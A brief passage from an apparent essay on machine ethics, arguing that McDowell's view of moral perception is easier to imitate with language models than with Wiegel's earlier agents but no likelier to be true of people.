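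The same goes for moral perception. McDowell thinks that a good person sees what a situation requires, much as one sees that a friend is upset. Wiegel's agents could not do this, but language models can now attempt it, as with the underwriter's remark about the company marathon. McDowell's account is therefore easier to imitate in software than it was in 2007, but no more likely to be true of people.
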